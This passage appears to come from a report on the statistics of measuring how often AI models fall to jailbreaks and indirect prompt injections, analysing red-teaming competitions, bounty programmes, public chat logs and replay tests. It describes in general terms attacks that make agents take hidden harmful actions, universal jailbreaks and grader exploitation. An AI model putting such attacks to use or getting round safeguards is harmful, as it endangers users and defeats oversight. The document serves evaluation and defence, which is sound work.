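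A cheaper approach is to send every flagged reply to a second grader. If both graders have a false-alarm rate of 1% and make unrelated mistakes, they will both flag only one harmless reply in 10,000, and the share of goals with a false success after 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so a person should check at least some of the replies that both flag. Attempts must also resume whenever the second grader rejects a success, to avoid the false plateau that Hughes and colleagues found.

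## Public red-teaming competitions

In the experiments above, researchers decided how many attempts to make at each goal. In a public competition, participants choose what to attack, how long to keep trying and what to do after a success, much as the users recorded in a deployment log do. But the organisers set the goals and grade the results, so an analyst doesn't have to guess what each participant was trying to get.

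### One competition, several failure rates

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Each of its 41 scenarios put an AI agent in the middle of a task, such as sorting email or fixing code. Participants wrote part of something the agent would read, such as a marketing email. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from its user. They could switch freely between scenarios and between 13 models.

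A participant could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for grading. After the organisers removed exact duplicates, the data contained 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions from 464 people, and 8,648 of the submissions succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission.

The rate per submission is higher because participants submitted only one in four attempts, and presumably left out most of the rest because they could see that the attack hadn't worked. A failure rate calculated from jailbreaks that users chose to report would have the same problem. The rate per attempt may be slightly too low, since attacks that would have passed the graders don't count as successes if nobody submitted them.

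Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding, or roughly 60. But participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), a total that excludes four pilot-round scenarios, as do all results for individual models. If the 60 successes had been spread randomly across the 37 scenarios, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one.

Differences in difficulty probably explain much of this clustering, as in the system-card tests. Participants' choices of which scenarios to attack may explain some of it too, because a scenario that few people attacked would look safe. The figure of 13 also depends on the number of attempts, which averaged about 320 per scenario for Opus 4.5.

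Successful attacks on every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition. Dziemian and colleagues take this to confirm that even the more robust models remain vulnerable under sustained pressure. That may be right, but participants could reuse attacks that had already worked, so the count could keep rising long after they stopped finding new ones.

### Fifty people made most of the attempts

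The 50 most active participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts, with similar shares of submissions and successes. If the same 50 people lead on all three counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else but tried far more often.

Some findings rest on even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks for groups with nearly identical wording that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, using a single template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one participant each, and the remaining group came from nine.

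One template worked on so many of the models that this is good evidence they share a weakness, but it is poor evidence about how often attackers in general would succeed. Without that one participant, the counts of broken scenarios might have been quite different for some models. Anyone with the full data could check this by leaving out each participant in turn and recalculating every rate.

The same problem affects a ranking of 27 attack strategies by success rate. One person who repeats a strategy thousands of times can move it up or down the list. Dziemian and colleagues noticed this but left the data unchanged because they saw no clear way to remove the repetition. The top two strategies succeeded in 4.3% and 4.1% of about 14,000 attempts each. That difference could be due to chance even if every attempt were independent, and repetition makes the order even less certain.

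The organisers gave the models random names that differed between participants, so a model's reputation couldn't attract or deter attackers. The model selected by default was effectively random. They also removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and a model's success rate showed no clear relation to how many people attacked it.

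These precautions make comparisons between models fairer, but they don't equalise effort or catch an attack that its author has slightly reworded. Participants made 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 12,000 against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues warn about this uneven effort and say the absolute rates shouldn't be read as measures of security in real deployments. Participants also saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is often not true of real attackers.

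### How much information the attempts contain

Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each type of agent.

| Type of agent | Success rate | 95% interval | Independent attempts that would give this interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% | about 90,000 |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% | about 38,000 |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% | about 85,000 |

They don't explain how they calculated the intervals. The last column works backwards from the usual formula for a percentage, in which the interval extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the rate p. The three figures add up to about 213,000. This is so close to the number of attempts in the competition that the intervals almost certainly treat every attempt as independent. (Leaving out the pilot round may account for some of the difference.)

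Attempts by one person aren't independent, because that person has the same skill and favourite methods throughout. The design effect measures how much this matters. If each person makes m attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person, the variance of the success rate is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The average participant made about 585 attempts. If the outcomes of a participant's attempts have a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.01 = 6.8. The confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so it should be 2.6 times as wide as it would be if the attempts were independent.

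Modest differences between participants are enough to produce a correlation of 0.01. It would arise if participants' own success rates averaged 3.2% with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. If the standard deviation equaled the average, the correlation would be about 0.03 and the interval 4.5 times as wide.

Uneven effort widens the interval further. In that case, m should be the average number of attempts made by the person behind a randomly chosen attempt, which is the length-biased average from an earlier section. If 50 people share 88% of the attempts equally and the other 414 share the rest equally, that average is about 4,200. A correlation of 0.01 then makes the interval 6.6 times as wide. For the overall rate of 3.2%, the interval would run from 2.7% to 3.6% instead of from 3.1% to 3.3%, and the 271,588 attempts would be equivalent to about 6,300 independent ones. Effort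 was surely uneven among the 50 as well, so the true factor at that correlation would be higher.

The largest differences between models would remain after this correction. Participants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 times the rate for Opus 4.5. Small differences are less certain, such as the one between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). With 20,000 independent attempts on each, that gap would be nearly three standard errors, but only about one if clustering tripled the standard errors. Many participants attacked more than one model, which should cancel some of the error in such comparisons. An analyst could estimate how much by resampling whole participants instead of single attempts.

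### Sending the successful attacks again

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, taking up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Many failed against the same model they had originally worked on. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and the rate was similar for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A later section explains why attacks selected for having succeeded tend to do worse the second time. The competition recorded 8,648 successes, but fewer attacks than that would work reliably.

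The 2,679 attacks also form a benchmark for testing other models. Most of them come from successes against weak models, because there were more of those to include. The benchmark has 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44, or 1.6% of the total, from Opus 4.5. Those 44 were much more effective against other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time against each one. None of the 276 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

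A strong model's score on this benchmark therefore depends on how many of the attacks came from weak models. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of all attacks. Weighting the 13 source models equally would raise this to at least 4.8%, judging by the separate success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report.

The benchmark also favours models that weren't in the competition, because none of its attacks were selected for having worked on them. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released later, failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Selection explains only a small part of that gap. Even if all 344 attacks taken from Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, it would still have failed on 37% of the rest.

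### Gandalf and the session as a unit

Gandalf is an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password, with stronger defences at each level. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a version that ran for five weeks in 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Players averaged about 18 prompts each, compared with 585 attempts in the Arena. If every player had sent the same number of prompts, a correlation of 0.01 between the results of a player's prompts would widen a confidence interval by only 8%.

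The unit of analysis is the session, which covers one player's attempts at one level and ends when the player enters the right password or gives up. There were 36,286 sessions. The main measure of security is the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions in which the player never succeeds. A player who sends 300 prompts at one level therefore counts the same as one who sends three.

But the measure still depends on attackers' patience, like the raw count in the ten-user example, so a defence could score better simply because attackers get bored with its level and quit. Pfister and colleagues also propose measuring how many attacks each successful exploit requires. They publish the prompts, so an analyst could draw the full survival curve.

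Gandalf handles differences between players better than the Arena does. The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of chatbot, and it shuffled the order of the three middle levels, so players couldn't move to the combinations they found easiest.

Randomisation at the start doesn't correct for later selection, because players reach a level only by passing the ones before it. Everyone who tried the last level had already beaten every middle level, and only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat it, depending on the kind of chatbot. Unselected players would presumably have done worse. Selection also complicates comparisons between models. An early level was slightly harder with GPT-4o mini, so the players who passed it with that model were probably a little more skilled. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare the middle levels only by how much security each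 adds to that early level.

They also insist on measuring attackers and ordinary users separately, since a single failure rate for a mixed log describes neither group. With this separation, they study a defence that ends a session after a set number of suspicious prompts. With a limit of three, the strongest set of filters stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the filters when each prompt was judged separately. The estimate comes from replaying recorded sessions, so it doesn't account for players who would have been more careful if they had known about the limit.

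How much a filter disrupts ordinary users is harder to estimate this way. Pfister and colleagues had only single prompts from ordinary users, so they built sessions by drawing prompts at random. This spreads false alarms evenly, but in practice they may fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts and everyone sends ten. If the flags fall at random, about one user in 9,000 gets at least three. Suppose instead that the flags all fall on one user in 30, whose work resembles an attack, and that 30% of those users' prompts are flagged. Then about one in 49 of all users gets at least three flags.

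### Six thousand emails without a success

In some public competitions, no attacker succeeds. In early 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, posted it on the forum Hacker News and invited people to make the agent reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. Irarrázaval reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days (*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, 2026). By June, 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and all had failed, according to *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026).

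Zero successes don't imply a success rate of zero. If each attempt has a chance p of success, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n attempts all fail, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For 6,000 emails, that is 0.05%. An attacker with that chance per email would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 emails.

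The rule assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but these emails were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the 2,000 people counts as a single attempt, the bound rises to 0.15%.

The agent's behaviour also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that looked similar to earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume of email suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent with such a note in memory may be much harder to fool than one that receives a single malicious email among ordinary ones. If only the first 500 emails tested the agent in its normal state, the bound is 0.6%, or 12 times the original figure.

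The bound also doesn't cover attackers who didn't take part. Suppose one attacker in 2,000 has a method that always works. A random group of 2,000 attackers would include nobody with that method 37% of the time. Willison similarly says that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail. Irarrázaval notes that most of the attacks were single emails and thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous.

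### Hours without a jailbreak

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its constitutional classifiers, additional models that screen requests and replies for dangerous information, mainly about weapons. The attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that none of the 183 active participants in the first programme found one. They estimated from usage logs that the participants had worked for 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417).

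All 183 participants' times are therefore censored. They averaged 26 hours each, so the rule of three, which works for hours as well as attempts, gives a maximum rate of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. This treats the hours as interchangeable, but a jailbreak may need many hours of work by one person. If it takes one person 30 hours, a thousand people who each spend ten hours will not find it.

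A week-long public demonstration of a later version shows how quickly such a record can change. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement of the same research, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system over about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four people succeeded in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A report written on the fifth day would have contained only censored times. The late successes could reflect accumulated learning, or the prizes of up to $20,000 that Anthropic announced on the third day.

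*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of "high-risk" attacks on four more systems. An attack is high-risk if it gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions in enough detail. The intervals in the table follow from the counts if the attacks were found independently of one another.

| System | Queries | High-risk attacks found | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
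|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production version is the most robust. It has the lowest rate, but also the fewest queries. If it were only as strong as the earlier design, there would still be about a 15% chance of it having no more than one of the 14 finds across the two. The questions and rewards also changed between programmes, so the counts alone are weak evidence for the ranking.

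The denominator includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because some participants may have used the access for other purposes. The cutoff is a reasonable way to separate attackers from ordinary users, but it would also exclude the queries of an attacker skilled enough to avoid nearly all refusals.

The one successful attack on the production version took its finder 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of the four systems. A minimum tends to be higher when there are fewer finds, and this one is based on a single find. It also excludes the time of everyone who failed. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total for this one find, and an attacker deciding whether to start would want to know that figure as well as the 30 hours.

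Money also gives participants a reason to look for mistakes in the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports in the first programme mostly exploited the automatic grader, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to include the right details. False alarms may be more common among submissions to a competition that pays for passing the grader than in ordinary traffic, whereas the earlier arithmetic assumed that they occur at random.

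Even a large programme may not include the attackers who matter most. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues say that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

When experts continue until they succeed, their time to success is observed rather than censored. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests up to late 2025, in which the institute's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for every system they attacked. One system took them ten minutes to jailbreak, and another, tested six months later, took more than seven hours for requests about biological misuse. The testers had more experience by then, so the 40-fold increase may understate the improvement in safeguards. However, the comparison uses only one time per system, and the shorter time depended on a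 weakness that was already public.

The times also varied with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. None of these times can be compared directly with the 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first programme, because an hour of an expert team's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a volunteer's.

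FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures the effort needed to break a model in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported tests of four models under identical conditions. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The costs for the latter two are censored, meaning they are known only to exceed what was spent on the tests, so the average cost across all four models can't be calculated.

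## Logs of real conversations

Competition organisers know who made each attempt and what it was for. Public logs of everyday chatbot use usually lack at least one of these facts, so researchers have to analyse whatever unit the log provides, most often the conversation. This limits what they can learn about retries.

### Counting conversations without their users

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. About 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from websites where people could try many models. The rest included conversations from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their favourite ChatGPT conversations.

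Creo and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of each side of a conversation. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both sides were toxic and as an unsuccessful one if only the user was. By this definition, 36,288 of 110,229 jailbreak attempts (33%) succeeded.

That figure isn't the chance that an attempt works. Someone who politely asks for bomb-making instructions counts as an ordinary user. The success rate also depends on how attempts are divided into conversations. If an attacker sends ten toxic requests and only the last one works, the rate is 100% if they were all in one conversation, but 10% if each was in a new one. The cleaning steps dealt with incomplete submissions and missing scores, but not with repeats by the same user.

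Creo and colleagues' main finding is that jailbreaks are hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, by measures such as vocabulary and how far the text can be compressed. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. Repeats probably don't change this for typical conversations. Creo and colleagues also infer a practical limit on how sophisticated attackers get, which repeats could affect more because the most sophisticated attacks are rare and may come from very few people. Part of the evidence for the limit is that no measure followed a power law, but thousands of copies of one jailbreak, such as "Narotica" in WildChat, could prevent any smooth curve from fitting. Repeating the analysis with one copy of each jailbreak per user would test whether repeats affected the result.

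Retries could also affect a trend in the WildChat data. In June 2023 the chatbot's replies became less toxic, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before. Creo and colleagues credit updates to the models. A shift towards fewer, more persistent users would also lower the failure rate, as in the two-group example, but the timing of the updates makes the first explanation more likely. Researchers could use WildChat's scrambled IP addresses to check whether attempts per user changed.

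About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) are simulated, although the paper describes its dataset as real user interactions from ten months of 2023. The 19,650 harmless requests are real and come from WildChat. To make the simulated jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues took 76 templates from a website where visitors voted on them. For each day they drew ten at random, favouring templates that were popular or rising fast, and added a harmful request to each. Another 900 jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. A search of the WildChat requests found only 54, though it could have missed jailbreaks that didn't work on the model used for the search.

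The unit of analysis is a single request, and the jailbreaks aren't linked to any users. Piet and colleagues removed duplicates from the forum data, which reduced 3,219 prompts to 2,674 before further filtering. The simulation then repeats the website's templates by design, about 39 times each on average.

These repeats affect the main result, that a jailbreak detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Missing one template that makes up 5% of the jailbreaks raises this rate as much as missing 50 templates that make up 0.1% each. The rate is useful for predicting how many jailbreak messages will get through, but it is a poor measure of how many different jailbreaks the detector misses. A real log would also contain attackers' early drafts, which may be harder to recognise than the finished templates. Piet and colleagues say that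 testing on providers' own traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible.

### What linked conversations and follow-ups reveal

An analyst can see retries across conversations only if the log links those conversations to one person. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, grouped 139,535 WildChat conversations by scrambled IP address, which gave 7,955 apparent users. They compared only the first message of each conversation, not the follow-ups.

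Among regular users, about 65% of new conversations brought a new type of request. The other 35% closely resembled an earlier request. Some of these may be retries, but a person who asks for a similar summary every week would look the same. In discussing future work, Zhu and colleagues mention that a user might open several near-identical conversations to see what the model does, but they don't measure how often this happens.

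The study's main finding is that people settle on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five conversations. Retries would make neighbouring conversations more alike, but they would explain the growing similarity only if people retried more as they gained experience. If attackers have similar habits, an analyst learns less from ten rewordings by one person than from ten by different people. The study leaves out anyone with three or fewer conversations, which would include attackers who quickly succeeded or gave up.

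Zhu and colleagues also use survival analysis, but the event they measure is a user leaving the site. A study of model failures would treat that departure as censoring. Users whose early phrasing was more varied stayed longer. An increase of 0.1 on the paper's scale of difference was associated with 58% to 77% more days of use. If varied phrasing also helps jailbreaks succeed, the censoring is informative, and a Kaplan-Meier curve that ignores phrasing will be biased.

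Failure rates can also vary with the number of messages in a conversation. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 25 students submitted 194 of their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks and reported what they had wanted and how it went. These were ordinary tasks such as coursework, so a failure means that the student didn't get what they needed. The failure rate was 30.0% in conversations with follow-ups (roughly 36 of 120) and 12.0% in those with a single request (roughly 9 of 75).

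Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages, compared with 3.1 for successful ones. They made up 23% of conversations but about 37% of messages, so a random sample of messages would overrepresent failed conversations.

People often follow up because the first reply was poor, and this alone can produce the pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of a good reply, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. After a bad first reply, half of users quit and half try once more. Then 25% of single-request conversations end with a bad reply, compared with 62.5% of the others. The ratio is 2.5, the same as the students reported, even though the chance of a good reply never changes during a conversation.

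Long conversations may also cause failures. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Comparing short conversations with long ones can't separate this effect from the effect of repeated attempts. An analyst also shouldn't compare two models only at equal conversation lengths, because a worse model may cause more follow-ups, and the comparison would hide that part of its effect.

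The students chose which conversations to submit, so the 23% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails them. The difference between 30% and 12% is about 3.2 standard errors if the conversations are independent, and about 2.5 if outcomes for the same student have a correlation of 0.1. The difference is probably real for conversations like these, but it may not apply to jailbreaks.

The students' comments contain information that logs don't. One student stopped because it was "too much work to continue troubleshooting". Another sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but said about 10% of the answers were inaccurate. Ojewale and colleagues found no sign of this failure in the transcript.

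### Sicker patients and busier users

Medical researchers face a similar problem with records from routine care. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* explains that people in worse health see doctors more often. People with more appointments also have more chances to be diagnosed, which *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* calls "informed presence" bias. In a deployment log, heavy users likewise give the grader more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake.

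One way to correct for uneven visits is to estimate each patient's expected visit rate from their recorded history and weight each visit by the inverse of that rate. Kalia, Saarela and colleagues (2023) use calibrated weights of this kind in *Estimation of marginal structural models under irregular visits and unmeasured confounder*.

Suppose users send ten requests an hour after a partial answer, and each request has a 20% chance of causing a failure. After a flat refusal, they send one request an hour, with a 1% chance of failure. If the log covers equal numbers of both kinds of hour, about 18% of requests fail. Giving each request in the busy hours a tenth of the weight lowers this to 10.5%, the rate the log would show if users sent requests at the same pace after both kinds of response.

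This weighting corrects for differences in pace, but not for stopping. A user who leaves after a success has a request rate of zero, and weighting cannot supply the missing attempts. In the two-group example, everyone still trying makes the next attempt, so the weights are all equal and the failure rate stays at 5.8%. The weighting also works only if the log records whatever drives both the pace and the outcomes. If a hidden trait such as skill affects both, analysts can model them jointly, an approach that *Mixed‐effects models* develops for clinic visits. Such corrections seem to be rare even in medicine. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* found that only one of 44 studies used a method designed for informative visit times.

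Heavy users can also distort randomised experiments such as A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that heavy users can contribute substantially to the bias of short tests, and proposes a resampling method to correct it.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot every day, and 9,000 others each have a one-in-30 chance of using it on any day. A one-week test includes all the daily users but only about 1,900 of the others. Daily users are 10% of the population and 34% of the test. If a safeguard lowers the failure rate by 10 percentage points for daily users and 1 point for the rest, the test shows an average benefit of 4.1 points, while the true average is 1.9. Randomly assigning people to use the chatbot with or without the safeguard doesn't help, because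 both groups have too many daily users. Weighting each person by the inverse of their chance of appearing that week would correct the estimate, if the company can estimate those chances.

Two versions of a model can also attract different requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the better model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the other on 30%. The better model's routine emails are also more impressive, which encourages its users to try difficult ones. After two rounds, its overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the worse model. Similarly, if a model refuses simple requests more firmly, attackers might switch to stronger jailbreaks, and its failure rate per attempt could rise. Li's main results assume that every user sends the same number of messages, so they don't cover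 people who retry until they succeed.

Publishing an event's rate both per user and per message lets readers estimate roughly how concentrated it is. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that an affected user sent about one-seventh as many flagged messages as an average user sent messages of any kind. If the average user sent 21 messages a week, an affected user sent about three flagged messages. Because the published figures are heavily rounded, the true fraction could be anywhere from a fifteenth to nearly a quarter.

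Neither percentage accounts for how long people kept writing. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that OpenAI's categories overlap, so adding the percentages for different conditions wouldn't give the total share of users affected. OpenAI also said its update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. If that figure comes from everyday traffic, it could partly reflect a change in how many messages distressed users sent.

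### Feedback as a second filter

Some developers judge replies by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users then affect the data both by how often they try and by whether they rate the reply. Dissatisfied users usually click more often, so a simple average of the ratings makes the model look worse than it is.

Suppose 1,000 replies on one topic receive 40 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, 40% of the replies were good. But the counts would be the same if 800 replies were good and 200 were bad, with 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users clicking. In that case, 80% of the replies were good.

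Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, explain that the feedback counts provide two equations for three unknowns: the share of good replies and the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Collecting more clicks doesn't solve this. Their method assumes that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to, with a wide margin around both numbers. It sorts conversations into topics, estimates the share of good replies in each, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations rather than their share of the feedback.

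A test of the method used simulated clicks on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every reply. In the main test, 62% of replies were good. The simple average of the clicks gave an estimate of 26%, and the method gave 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Across 50 simulations with different random clicks, the interval always contained the true value. Similar models without the assumptions about click rates missed the true value by 22 to 33 percentage points.

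The conditions of the main test favoured the method. Satisfied users in the simulation had an average click rate of 7%, the same value the assumption was centred on, and dissatisfied users were typically about three times as likely to click. The analysis dropped nearly half of the replies because they didn't fit any topic. When the simulation made both groups equally likely to click, the method was off by 12.5 points and the simple average by 2.5, so it makes sense for a developer to try several assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys that put the ratio of negative to positive feedback between 1.5 and 6. Using that range for the click rates in the example with 40 thumbs-ups gives estimates from 50% to 80% good replies.

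Attackers violate the method's other assumptions. The method assumes that, within a topic, whether a user clicks a feedback button depends only on whether the reply was good. But a user is probably more annoyed after a sixth bad reply than after the first, and more likely to click. The method also assumes honest feedback. Dangerous instructions satisfy an attacker, so attackers may give a thumbs-up when the model fails and a thumbs-down when it correctly refuses. Morandi and Viswanathan leave adversarial feedback to future work.

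### When accounts don't match people

Corrections that follow a user over time all depend on knowing which attempts belong to the same person. But an attacker may open several accounts, and several people may share one. The table shows how these problems change the estimates in the two-group example, where 2,000 people each make up to 20 attempts. In the middle column, each person opens a new account after every five unsuccessful attempts. In the last column, random pairs of people share an account and take turns, and the analyst treats each account as one run.

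| Estimate | One account each | New account after 5 attempts | Two people per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent users | 2,000 | 4,748 | 1,000 |
| Failures per attempt | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Failures on first attempts | 25.5% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| ASR@5 | 50.9% | 24.9% | 66.3% |
| ASR@20 | 59.1% | unknown | 79.5% |

Splitting attempts across accounts lowers ASR@5 because people with hard goals open more accounts, and each account counts as a new run. It also makes ASR@20 impossible to estimate, since no account has more than five attempts. Sharing an account raises ASR@5 because the account counts as a success if either person succeeds, and the second person may have an easier goal. Neither changes the per-attempt rate, but that rate has all the problems described earlier.

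Shared addresses might also explain part of Zhu and colleagues' finding about retention. If several people use one IP address, its early messages will probably vary more in phrasing, and the address will stay active until the last of them leaves. Varied phrasing would then be correlated with longer use even if no individual's phrasing affected how long they stayed. Repeating the analysis without addresses that appear to be shared would test this.

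Removing identifiers for privacy can also split runs. If a log has no user identifiers, every conversation appears to come from a new person. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT also lack timestamps, according to Creo and colleagues, so an analyst couldn't put one person's conversations in order even after linking them. A developer can instead replace each account name with a random code, but changing the code every month still splits runs that continue into the next month. MonitrLLM stored a random code in each student's browser, so a student who installed the extension in a second browser would have counted as two people.

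Similar phrasing might help to identify accounts that belong to the same person. On Zhu and colleagues' scale, one person's successive requests differed in phrasing by 0.08 to 0.11 on average, while requests from different people differed by about 0.16. But strangers who paste the same jailbreak would look like one person, and linking accounts this way could undo the privacy that removing names was meant to provide.

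A developer can calculate each rate twice, once treating every account as a separate person and once merging accounts that share a payment card, a device or another strong clue. If one model looks safer than another both ways, mistakes in matching accounts to people are less likely to explain the difference. If the ranking changes, the developer needs better evidence about who is behind the accounts before relying on either result.

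## Replaying logged prompts and sampling at random

The corrections so far use the replies already in a log. A developer can also replay logged prompts, which means sending them to a model again and grading the new replies. The new replies don't depend on who gave up or got banned, but the result still depends on which prompts the developer replays. Replaying prompts that once caused a failure gives a misleading rate.

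### Why a prompt that worked once often fails the second time

Suppose the chance of failure varies between prompts according to the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution from an earlier section. The model fails on a random prompt 9% of the time. If an analyst collects prompts that people sent once and that caused a failure, the model will fail on 26% of them when the analyst sends them again. This rate is above 9% because the collection favours prompts that exploit a real weakness, but far below 100% because it also includes prompts that caused a failure by chance.

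If a prompt has caused k failures in n attempts, its average chance on the next attempt is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

| What the log shows for the prompt | Chance of failure on replay |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9.1% |
| One refusal | 7.4% |
| One failure | 25.9% |
| Nine refusals, then a failure | 9.7% |
| Ten failures in ten attempts | 72.2% |

A user who resends one prompt until the model complies may leave nine refusals and one failure in the log. A reviewer who sees only the failure might mistake the prompt for a powerful jailbreak, even though the model is hardly more likely to fail on it than on a random prompt.

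Grading errors make the drop on replay steeper, because some of the logged failures were only false alarms.

Replaying logged failures can make a model look improved when it hasn't changed. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 prompts that each caused one failure, then replays them on a model identical to the old one. It will fail on about 260, which looks like a 74% improvement over the original 1,000 failures. Replaying the prompts on both models removes that error, but the prompts were still selected because the old model failed on them. If the new model has the same average chance of failure but unrelated weaknesses, it will fail on about 90 of the prompts, compared with 260 for the old model.

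For a fixed number of replies, sending more prompts fewer times each gives a more precise estimate of the average chance of failure. With 10,000 replies, sending 10,000 random prompts once each gives a standard error of 0.29 percentage points. Sending 100 random prompts 100 times each gives 1.26 points, because so few prompts represent the range of difficulty poorly. One reply per prompt can't show how much the prompts differ, but two give a rough idea. In this example, both replies would be failures for 2.4% of prompts, compared with 0.8% if every prompt had the average chance.

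### Attacks that succeed on paper

In the Arena's reruns, many previously successful attacks failed against the same model. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) describe the same problem with published attack methods, citing a jailbreak prompt that worked in five of ten attempts despite a published success rate of 80%. Both figures could be right, since a method can find a working prompt for 80% of goals even if each prompt works only half the time.

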